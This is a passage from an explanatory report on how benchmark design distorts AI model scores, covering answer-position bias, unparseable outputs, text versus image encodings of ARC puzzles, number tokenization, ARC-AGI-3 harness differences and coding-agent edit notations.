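Lasik and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models can favor an option because of its position in the list or because of its letter. The effect on the score depends on the answer key. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and picks A whenever it's unsure. With four options and right answers spread evenly, it gets about 10 of the other 40 right. If A is correct 40% of the time, it gets about 16, and a model that favors D gets fewer than 10. Suzgun and colleagues therefore rotated the position of the right answer from A to E. Rotation keeps such a preference from raising scores on average, but the preference can still distort individual answers. Repeating every question with the options in different orders and taking a majority vote can help with that, but it takes more computation.

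The instructions can create a similar bias. An earlier version of the Polish medical benchmark included a sample answer to show the required format, and Lasik and colleagues found that models tended to choose the letter in the sample. They shortened the instruction and restricted most models' output to valid answers. PLLuM-70B, a Polish model, then rose from 39% to 57%, overtaking Bielik-11B, which rose only from 55% to 56%. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose to 56% from 17%, which was below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Since the researchers changed the instruction and the output restriction together, we can't tell how much of these gains came from removing the sample and how much from making the answers readable.

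Some models favor an option because of its content. Another test replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct". Most models did much worse, but MediPhi improved on the Polish exams, apparently because it chose that option too often.

### Answers the software cannot read

How often a parser fails to find the answer depends on the model. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser that searches for fixed text patterns failed to find the answer in 47% of MMLU-Pro responses from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 3% of those from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On the school science test ARC-Challenge, it failed on 98% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model and none from the next size up.

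*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on seven tasks in five formats. The index is the same as Sclar and colleagues' spread, the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst formats. It averaged 2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76 points for Phi-4. With the JSON format, Phi-4 put its answer inside a markdown code block 85% of the time, although the instructions ruled out markdown. The parser could read only 2.8% of its answers, and about a quarter of those were right, so 0.7% of all its answers counted as correct.

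Mehta tested four models, all from 2024, and concludes that unreadable answers cause most of the format effect. This is almost certainly true of Phi-4, but the test made unreadable answers likely by limiting replies to 24 tokens, even though one format asked for reasoning before the answer. The scoring rule also marks every unreadable answer wrong, which partly explains the strong statistical link between readability and accuracy.

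Newer models have the same problem on a smaller scale. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on unpublished problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language. The scoring software compared answers with the key by position, so one missing line could cause all later answers to be marked wrong. The researchers then added a script that made simple repairs, such as removing item numbers. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 61.0 to 75.1 out of 100 and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 49.6 to 56.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's score stayed at 52.2, so it fell from ahead of Gemini to behind it.

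With only 14 tasks, the gap between GPT and Gemini could be due to chance. The script had a larger effect on Linguini, an older set of linguistics problems that the researchers had used to develop the script. GPT's lead over Gemini on Linguini shrank from 18 points to less than one.

Requiring a fixed structure seems to lower some models' scores. In a contest that Sánchez and colleagues ran for small models, teams that tried output with and without JSON scored an average of 4.7 points lower when they used JSON. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues compared JSON, XML and simple labelled values in 13 open-weight models extracting information such as names from text. The choice of format changed F1 scores by 2 to 46 points. F1 combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

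Whether an answer that can't be parsed should count as wrong depends on how the output will be used. Broken JSON is a failure if another program has to read it, but a stray code block hardly matters to a person. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Long, Nguyen and colleagues) therefore uses two performance scores, one for when the model follows the required format and one regardless of format.

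### Giving each model its best format

Some evaluators let each model use the format it handles best. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) show in *Models Know Models Best* how much this can matter when software scores answers by their probabilities. They tested 22 models in two formats. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options and the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the completion format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the options' full texts, adjusted for length.

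On MMLU, models averaged 64% with letters and 40% with completion. On HellaSwag, they averaged 34% with letters and 71% with completion. This is likely because many exam questions, like those in MMLU, make little sense without the list of options, while HellaSwag involves continuing a text, which language models learn to do in training.

OLMES, an evaluation standard published in 2025, uses whichever of the two formats gives the better result, according to Lee and colleagues. This avoids mistaking a model's trouble with answer letters for a lack of knowledge. But two models' scores may then come from different tasks, and taking the higher of two scores tends to overstate accuracy by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 60% in both formats, the higher of two independent scores on 100 items averages almost 63%.

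Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to choose a format for each question, using records of which format had worked better for a model. Compared with the better fixed format, this raised average accuracy by about 7 points on PIQA and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, and by almost 6 on HellaSwag. The researchers interpret these gains as evidence of hidden ability.

A more worrying explanation is that the classifier exploits the position of the correct answer, which it receives along with the question. If a model tends to choose A, the classifier can learn to use the letter format when A is correct and the completion format when it isn't. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, Qwen3 0.6B scored 53% with its better fixed format, barely above chance. With the classifier it reached 81%, ahead of the much larger Qwen3 8B at 71%. This seems more likely to come from the answer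 key leaking into the choice of format than from the smaller model being more capable.

### Solving a puzzle or writing out the moves

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether the results of a test showed a limit of the models' reasoning or a limit of the test's response type. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move.

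The study compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better while using fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On hard puzzles, both kinds' accuracy dropped to zero, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the models had reached their output limits, which the scoring program couldn't distinguish from failed reasoning. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution because the boat was too small for the number of travellers, but the scoring program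 still counted them as failures.

The output limit can't fully explain the failures, since accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed by about 10 disks, when the full list of 1,023 moves would still have fit. Occasional errors could explain some of them. A single wrong move spoils the solution, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.999^1023) of completing all 1,023. At 99% per move, it succeeds about once in 30,000 attempts.

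The comment instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, and models could write one for 15 disks. This is limited evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the method in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse. These results suggest that the models had trouble carrying out the method for the Tower of Hanoi rather than finding it.

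Writing out a thousand moves is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure whether a model can find a method, but it is part of the ability being tested if the test is meant to measure whether a model can follow a long procedure without mistakes. The best evidence for a failure of reasoning comes from a much shorter puzzle, a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it, though it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves.

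## Text, images and tokens: how the same task is encoded

A person solving a grid puzzle looks at coloured squares. A language model taking the same test usually gets rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Comparing their scores therefore also compares the two input formats.

Models process every type of input as a sequence of units. Software splits text into tokens, images into small square patches and, for models that accept speech, audio into short segments. Information that is obvious in one format can be hard to recover from another, and how hard depends on the model.

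### Coloured squares and rows of digits

The best-known grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to compare people and machines fairly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Evaluators nearly always give models the grids as text. The prompt in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), for example, explains that each cell is an integer from 0 to 9 representing a colour. The blog post *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) expresses doubt that most people could solve the puzzles in that form.

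In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same puzzles as text and as images. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had one attempt per task, with or without being able to run Python code, and always had to answer with a grid of digits. People had seen the puzzles only as images and had drawn their answers in an editor.

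| | Text | Image | Text, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – | – |

OpenAI's o3 scored 4 points higher than people when the tasks were given as text and 67 points lower when they were given as images. Without Python, all three models scored so low on images that their scores could hardly be used to compare them. With Python, o3 led Gemini by 15 points on text and 23 on images, so Gemini's score dropped more than o3's when the format changed from text to images.

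Many of the failures came from misreading the picture. Models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or matched a colour to the wrong digit. Even with Python, these errors occurred in 49% of o3's image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python probably helped because models could use computer vision software to read the cells.

### Right grids from the wrong rules

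Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer and sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule *intended* if it used the concept the task was about, and *unintended* if it fit the examples but relied on something else. One task was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The colour numbers are an arbitrary code that a person looking at coloured squares doesn't see.

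The rule a model states may not be the one it used to solve the task, but it matched the model's output grid in over 90% of cases. The next table compares the percentages of correct grids and intended rules, all from runs with Python. For text input, the intended-rule figures combine the study's separate percentages for correct and incorrect grids.

| | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Image: correct grids | Image: intended rules |
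|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With text inputs, accuracy overstated o3's and Gemini's ability to find the intended rule. About 27% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. With images, accuracy understated this ability in all three models, because they often found the intended rule but failed to produce the grid. When the input changed from text to images, o3's accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of tasks where it found the intended rule fell by only 17. For Claude, that share fell by 43 points, almost as much as its accuracy, so it may not have seen the images well enough to find the rule.

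In the table, o3 beat Claude on text by 21 points in correct grids, but the two were level on intended rules. Part of Claude's deficit arose because it sometimes added brackets or commas that the scoring rule didn't accept. When the researchers accepted other layouts, Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, which put it ahead of Gemini.

The comparison with people is weaker. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and excluding them raises the human figure from 7% to 9%. People also had no digits to build shortcuts from. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the text version might take the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version means humanlike abstraction. That seems right, but the gap between o3's 27% and the human 7%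 could still be partly due to the input format. o3's similar figure on images, 30%, is evidence against this, although o3 had Python and could have used it to turn the images back into numbers.

### Other ways to write a grid

If the digits are only a code, replacing them with other symbols should make no difference. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues swapped each digit for a symbol such as "&" or "@" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the original ARC, and from 22–23% to 13–17% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that the model has overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. This is plausible, but a tokenizer may also split rows of symbols differently from rows of digits, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

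Text also flattens the grid. Two cells that touch vertically end up a whole row apart in the sequence, so the model has to reconstruct the columns. An image keeps the layout, but its patches may not line up with the cells, which can blur details only one cell wide. *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) compared four text and five image encodings of the same grids, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one puzzle with five isolated coloured cells, the model located all five when spaces separated the digits. When the digits in each row ran together, it placed one cell a column too far right. Giving the model text and an image together raised the median similarity score of its finished grids by about 0.20 over text alone. The study used only five puzzles, so its evidence that encoding matters is stronger than its evidence for which encoding is best.

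### Images in late 2026

The models in the ConceptARC comparison date from 2025, and image input has become much more useful since. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the contest, described the three best open-source entries at the end of June. The winner, from Tufa Labs, ran a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which could view the board as an image, as a text grid or through a zoom tool, and chose between them as needed. The second and third entries both played from images.

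Tufa Labs attributed its gains to using several modalities and better base models. It later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Larger commercial models have scored higher, though ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. None of these results isolates the effect of image input, because the entries also differ in many other ways.

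Research on static puzzles still mostly presents them as digits. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, complain that researchers have rarely treated these visual puzzles as a vision problem. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote 1,600 new ConceptARC-style tasks and gave them to models only as rows of digits. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5 27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids.

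Outside grid puzzles, there is a much larger matched comparison. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, took 1,516 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures, between four and five per question on average. All 42 models they tested did worse with pictures, by 4 to 47 points. In a control test, they replaced the same words with images of the written words. This table shows six of the models:

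| Model | All text | Images of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3 78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

The results show clear format bias. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 are level on text, but Gemini leads by 12 points with pictures. InternVL3 78B is slightly ahead of Gemini on text but 20 points behind it with pictures. Reasoning models lost 10 points on average, and other models lost 25. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap.

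For the best models, the remaining gap may come from the test's pictures and choice of questions rather than from weak vision. Two people who had to identify the pictures from four options got 92% and 89% right, so some pictures were unclear even to people, and a question with four or five pictures is more likely to include an unclear one. The researchers also kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly as text, which favors the text version and may inflate the gap. When they rebuilt the test with GPT-5 mini as the filter, though, the ranking of nine models stayed the same.

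The stronger models in the table score almost as well when they must read a few words from an image. Putting a whole problem in an image seems to do more harm. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) compares three versions of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500: the original text, an image of that text, and the text extracted from that image. The third version shows how much of the loss comes from misreading. All models did worse on the images, even though they could recover the problem from them. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers an explanation. When the text came as an image, models wrote much shorter answers and tended to skip the step-by-step working. An evaluator who sees only the final score could mistake this for an inability to read the image or do the mathematics.

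### The same questions read aloud

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) found that voice models scored an average of 40.4 points lower than text models on matched questions. The gap was moderate for simple retrieval and very large for mathematics. Sound alone does not explain the gap, because the comparison also includes differences between products. OpenAI's GPT-realtime and GPT-5 are separate models, and a voice model has to start speaking quickly.

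*Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it tests each of four models on the same questions as speech and as text. All four did worse with speech, though the gap varied by model and benchmark. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni scored about 13 points lower with speech. Transcribing the speech first and giving the transcript to a language model recovered 7.5 of those points. On SpeechMMLU, a spoken exam benchmark, transcription lowered scores.

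Most of the overall gap came from one kind of puzzle, in which the model has to work out who is lying, so a different choice of tasks would have given a very different estimate of how much speech input lowers performance. But on questions where the sound itself holds clues to the answer, speech beat text by 34 points for Qwen2.5-Omni and 27 for MiniCPM-o, although some of this advantage came from how the models formatted their answers. The text and speech versions of those questions are not really the same task, since a transcript leaves out part of the evidence.

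### How tokens divide a sum

Tokenizers also differ in how they divide numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models read each digit as a separate token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open-weight models have tokens for groups of up to three digits. GPT-5's tokenizer forms groups of three from the left, with any remainder at the end. People who write commas in long numbers group the digits from the right. Here is 1234567 + 89012 = 1323579 in both groupings:

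| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | 890 · 12 | 132 · 357 · 9 |
| From the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | 89 · 012 | 1 · 323 · 579 |

If a tokenizer splits 1,234,567 and 89,012 into groups of three digits from the right, adding them works like ordinary column addition: 567 + 012 = 579, then 234 + 89 = 323, and the 1 stays as it is. If it groups the digits from the left, the first tokens are 123 and 890, which stand for 1,230,000 and 89,000. The model can't add these tokens directly and has to work out the place value of each one from the length of the whole number.

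Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, use arithmetic as an example of a test that hides an ability. They argue that, since language models perform much better when the digits are regrouped from the right, the models can do arithmetic but tokenization hinders their performance.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found evidence that this is only partly true. They gave models 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits, using two numbers of equal length. Every model that couldn't run code got much worse as the numbers grew, and most were already making mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which left no short token over. Many wrong answers began with the digits that result from shifting one number sideways before adding. The shift was most often three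 digits for Claude Opus 4.1, which seems to use three-digit tokens too, and one digit for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seems to read single digits. These patterns are hard to explain without tokenization.

But models with single-digit tokens made more of these shifting errors overall, so splitting numbers into digits doesn't solve the problem. Most of Claude's mistakes were instead wrong carries in borderline cases, where a column adds up to 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues model these as independent errors, which accumulate over a long sum as wrong moves do in the Tower of Hanoi. At an error rate of 1% per borderline carry, a sum with 15 such carries is correct 86% of the time. Regrouping the digits wouldn't obviously prevent these errors.

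Adding commas to the numbers in a benchmark isn't a neutral fix either. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which commas improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did as well or better with commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with formatted numbers, so a benchmark with commas in its numbers would put that model at a disadvantage.

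How much this still matters depends mainly on whether the model can run code. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could, it made few mistakes, mostly because it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may add more reliably. But developers still split numbers into tokens in different ways, and the effect isn't limited to addition. If an evaluator writes a row of a grid puzzle as 1004567890, GPT-5's tokenizer splits it into 100, 456, 789 and 0, so most tokens cover three cells. If the digits are separated by spaces, each digit gets its own token.

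## The harness around the model

When a model plays a game or works through a programming task, the harness can greatly affect its score. In one test by ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 98.0% in another, with the same reasoning setting.

Harnesses have this much influence because a language model retains nothing between calls, so it can use information from earlier steps only if that information is in its input. On each turn, the harness combines the instructions, some or all of the history and the latest result, and sends them to the model. It then looks for an action in the reply, carries it out and starts again. A coding agent that opened a file twenty steps ago can still use the contents only if the harness has kept them in the input. The harness also supplies the tools and determines what wording counts as a valid command.

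### Games without instructions

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the static grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo, and a click on one cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to show how the game works, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The board changes only when the player moves, so speed doesn't matter.

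The score depends on how few moves the player needs. For each completed level, ARC Prize compares the player's number of moves, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among people who finished the level:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one who needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that plays the first two levels at human efficiency, completes the third in twice as many moves as the baseline and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25% for the game.

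Squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves makes the benchmark sensitive to anything that causes wasted moves. A harness that halves the moves a model needs on a level can quadruple its score there, so a tripled score doesn't mean three times as many solved games. ARC Prize squares the ratio because otherwise a player who took twice as many moves as people would still get half the credit. The blogger momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that this punishes below-human performance for no reason and makes the score informative only near the human level. The scores at launch support the second objection, since the four leading models all scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

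ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score only 48%.

### One turn in the plain harness

ARC Prize first ran every model in the same plain harness, which provided the board as text and five short sentences of instructions to win and reply with an action. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the model can name its action in ordinary prose or JSON, and a click needs two coordinates from 0 to 63. Under the instructions, the harness would carry out the final action in the reply, so a model that announced a move and then mentioned an alternative could end up playing the alternative.

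The harness kept the model's visible replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. This seriously handicaps a reasoning model, which does most of its reasoning privately before writing a short reply. The model might infer that a certain key rotates a block, reply with only the name of the key, and have to infer the rule again on the next turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One board takes at least 4,096 characters, so no more than 42 boards fit. Level 6 of one public game takes about 50 moves, so even a model that played as efficiently as a person could lose the start of the level from its history before finishing it.

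Even this common harness changed. In June 2026, ARC Prize rewrote the instructions to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. It didn't retest the six models it had already run, because that would have cost about $40,000, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

### Why ARC Prize wanted a plain harness

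ARC Prize wanted to measure how well models handle problems that nobody has prepared them for, but a harness written by someone who knows the games can contain that person's solutions. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize also gave no tools to the models or its testers. In a separate experiment, it later let GPT-6 Astra write and run code. The model built programs such as a maze solver, and ARC Prize treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

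A second argument came from an experiment in which ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its own history with Python code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with specially built harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games.

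The example doesn't support that conclusion well. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% is itself a success on an unseen game. The experiment shows that the benefit of a harness varies greatly between games, but it provides little evidence about general settings not designed for these games.

### Keeping the reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two such settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The first, used through OpenAI's own interface, keeps the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. The second, compaction, replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. With both enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each move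 because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and ran the new test itself. Five days earlier, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had announced a record of 30.2% for a competitor's model, while GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's new 38.3% with Claude's 30.2%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score comes from the public games, while Claude's comes from hidden ones and was achieved without the new settings. The scores therefore can't show which model is better, but they do show that the harness was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

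François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. In a reply reported by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. It remained in dispute whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered, which would mean the harness was not really the same for all models.

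### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the semi-private games, a hidden set of 55 that it uses for commercial models. In the *Standard harness*, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's features for managing history, which for Astra were preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
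|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort levels, and the gap between the harnesses is wider at most levels. More reasoning generally helped in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter, where every score was close to the maximum. A researcher studying the value of extra reasoning would reach different conclusions depending on the harness.

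The bottom row suggests that lost reasoning is only part of the explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra presumably had no private reasoning to lose, yet the Provider Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, must be responsible. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it worked things out in its visible replies instead, which the harness kept.

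The Provider Adapter was also cheaper. At low effort, a run cost $21,298, compared with $38,166 in the Standard harness. Across the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it considers them measures of different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, in which each model has to select what to write down, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it.

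### Which companies' models gain most

The large gains for OpenAI's models are evidence of format bias only if other companies' models gain by a different amount. Faisal's report on ARC Prize's December 4 results gives Standard and Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its scores for the OpenAI and Google models match their Provider Adapter scores, so its score for Claude probably comes from that harness too.

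| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The harness appears to favor some models strongly. In the Standard harness, Claude leads GPT by 11 points and Gemini by 31. In the Provider Adapter, Claude is level with Gemini and about 2 points behind GPT. The 2-point difference means little, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once.

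All three models score nearly 100% in the Provider Adapter, so their gains differ mostly because they perform differently in the Standard harness. Claude may be better at choosing what to write down. Its visible replies may also happen to contain more of its thinking, which would help it even if its choices were no better. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Claude models' scores can also depend heavily on the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test, completed every level in the developer's general-purpose agent harness. Strands Agents was advertising its own software, and it presumably used the public games, since outsiders can't run the hidden ones. But a gain that large is hard to explain by easier games alone.

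The public figures for weaker models are difficult to use. The *Results* page lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35%, again without a harness. ARC Prize's policy is to label every result clearly, which matters here because a reader who compares Grok's 10% with GPT-6.2's 100% can't tell how much of the gap comes from the harness.

### A common interface or each company's own

OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. It trains its models with their reasoning kept in the history, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex also keep it. If a harness deletes the reasoning, it tests the model in a condition that the model was not trained for and that few users of those products encounter. OpenAI says it had already seen low scores on another public benchmark for the same reason.

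But each model then takes a somewhat different test. An evaluator can't see what the preserved reasoning contains, and a company could improve its score by tuning its memory features to the benchmark. Some of this uncertainty exists even in the plain harness, where the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concedes that a model might use tools behind its interface without the evaluator knowing.

The line between model and harness also changes over time. According to the paper, step-by-step reasoning began as a technique applied to models from outside, before OpenAI built it into o1. The paper predicts that the best ideas from harness research will follow the same path. momom2 therefore considers a ban on harnesses as strange as a ban on step-by-step reasoning would have been on the first ARC puzzles. momom2 predicted that the games would become easy once developers trained models to set up their own harness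 at the start of any task. This has partly happened. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, which recorded the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the order of planned moves. The best score in the plain harness rose from 0.5% at launch to 81.2% by December, although the new instructions may have contributed.

Much of the disagreement is about whether remembering one's own reasoning is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. That is reasonable to test, and the Standard harness still separates the leading models, while the Provider Adapter no longer does. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The test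 would be much harder for a person who forgot every thought after each move and had only written notes.

A buyer choosing a product that preserves reasoning has little reason to care about the Standard score, but it may be more useful to a developer whose software sends only the visible conversation back to the model.

### How a coding agent edits a file

Other things besides memory varied in these comparisons. The format in which a harness requires actions to be written can also hide a model's ability. A coding agent that has found a bug still has to specify which lines to change, and harnesses use different notations for this.

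In February 2026, the security researcher Can Bölük compared three notations on 16 models. Bölük's *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* describes 180 tasks, each made by adding a small bug, such as a reversed condition, to a file from the React software library. The model received a plain English description of the bug and had to restore the file.

With the *patch* notation, which Codex uses, the model writes a block of changes that follows strict layout rules. With *replace*, it copies the old text exactly, including every space, and then gives the new text. Bölük's own notation, *hashline*, attaches a short code to each line when the model reads the file. To change the second line, the model can refer to it as "2:f1" without copying its contents.

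Patch was the worst notation for nearly every model, and hashline did as well as or better than replace for most. The weakest models gained the most from switching to hashline. Grok Code Fast 1 went from 6.7% with patch to 68.3% with hashline, so its patch score greatly understated its ability to fix these bugs. Grok 4 produced invalid patches about half the time. Bölük suspects that OpenAI adapts its own models to patch, which would bias any benchmark that requires patch towards those models.

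Only some of this is evidence for hashline. Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3% with it, only 5 points better than with replace, so the large gains come mainly from abandoning patch. Bölük invented hashline and maintains the harness used in the test. The scoring compared each file with the original, so it could reject a correct repair written differently.

A smaller replication had mixed results. The developer nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, tested three models on 20 tasks in each of three programming languages, with one attempt per task. The first figure in each cell is for replace and the second for hashline:

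| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 70% | 80% → 85% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 90% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% → 50% | 75% → 70% | 45% → 55% |

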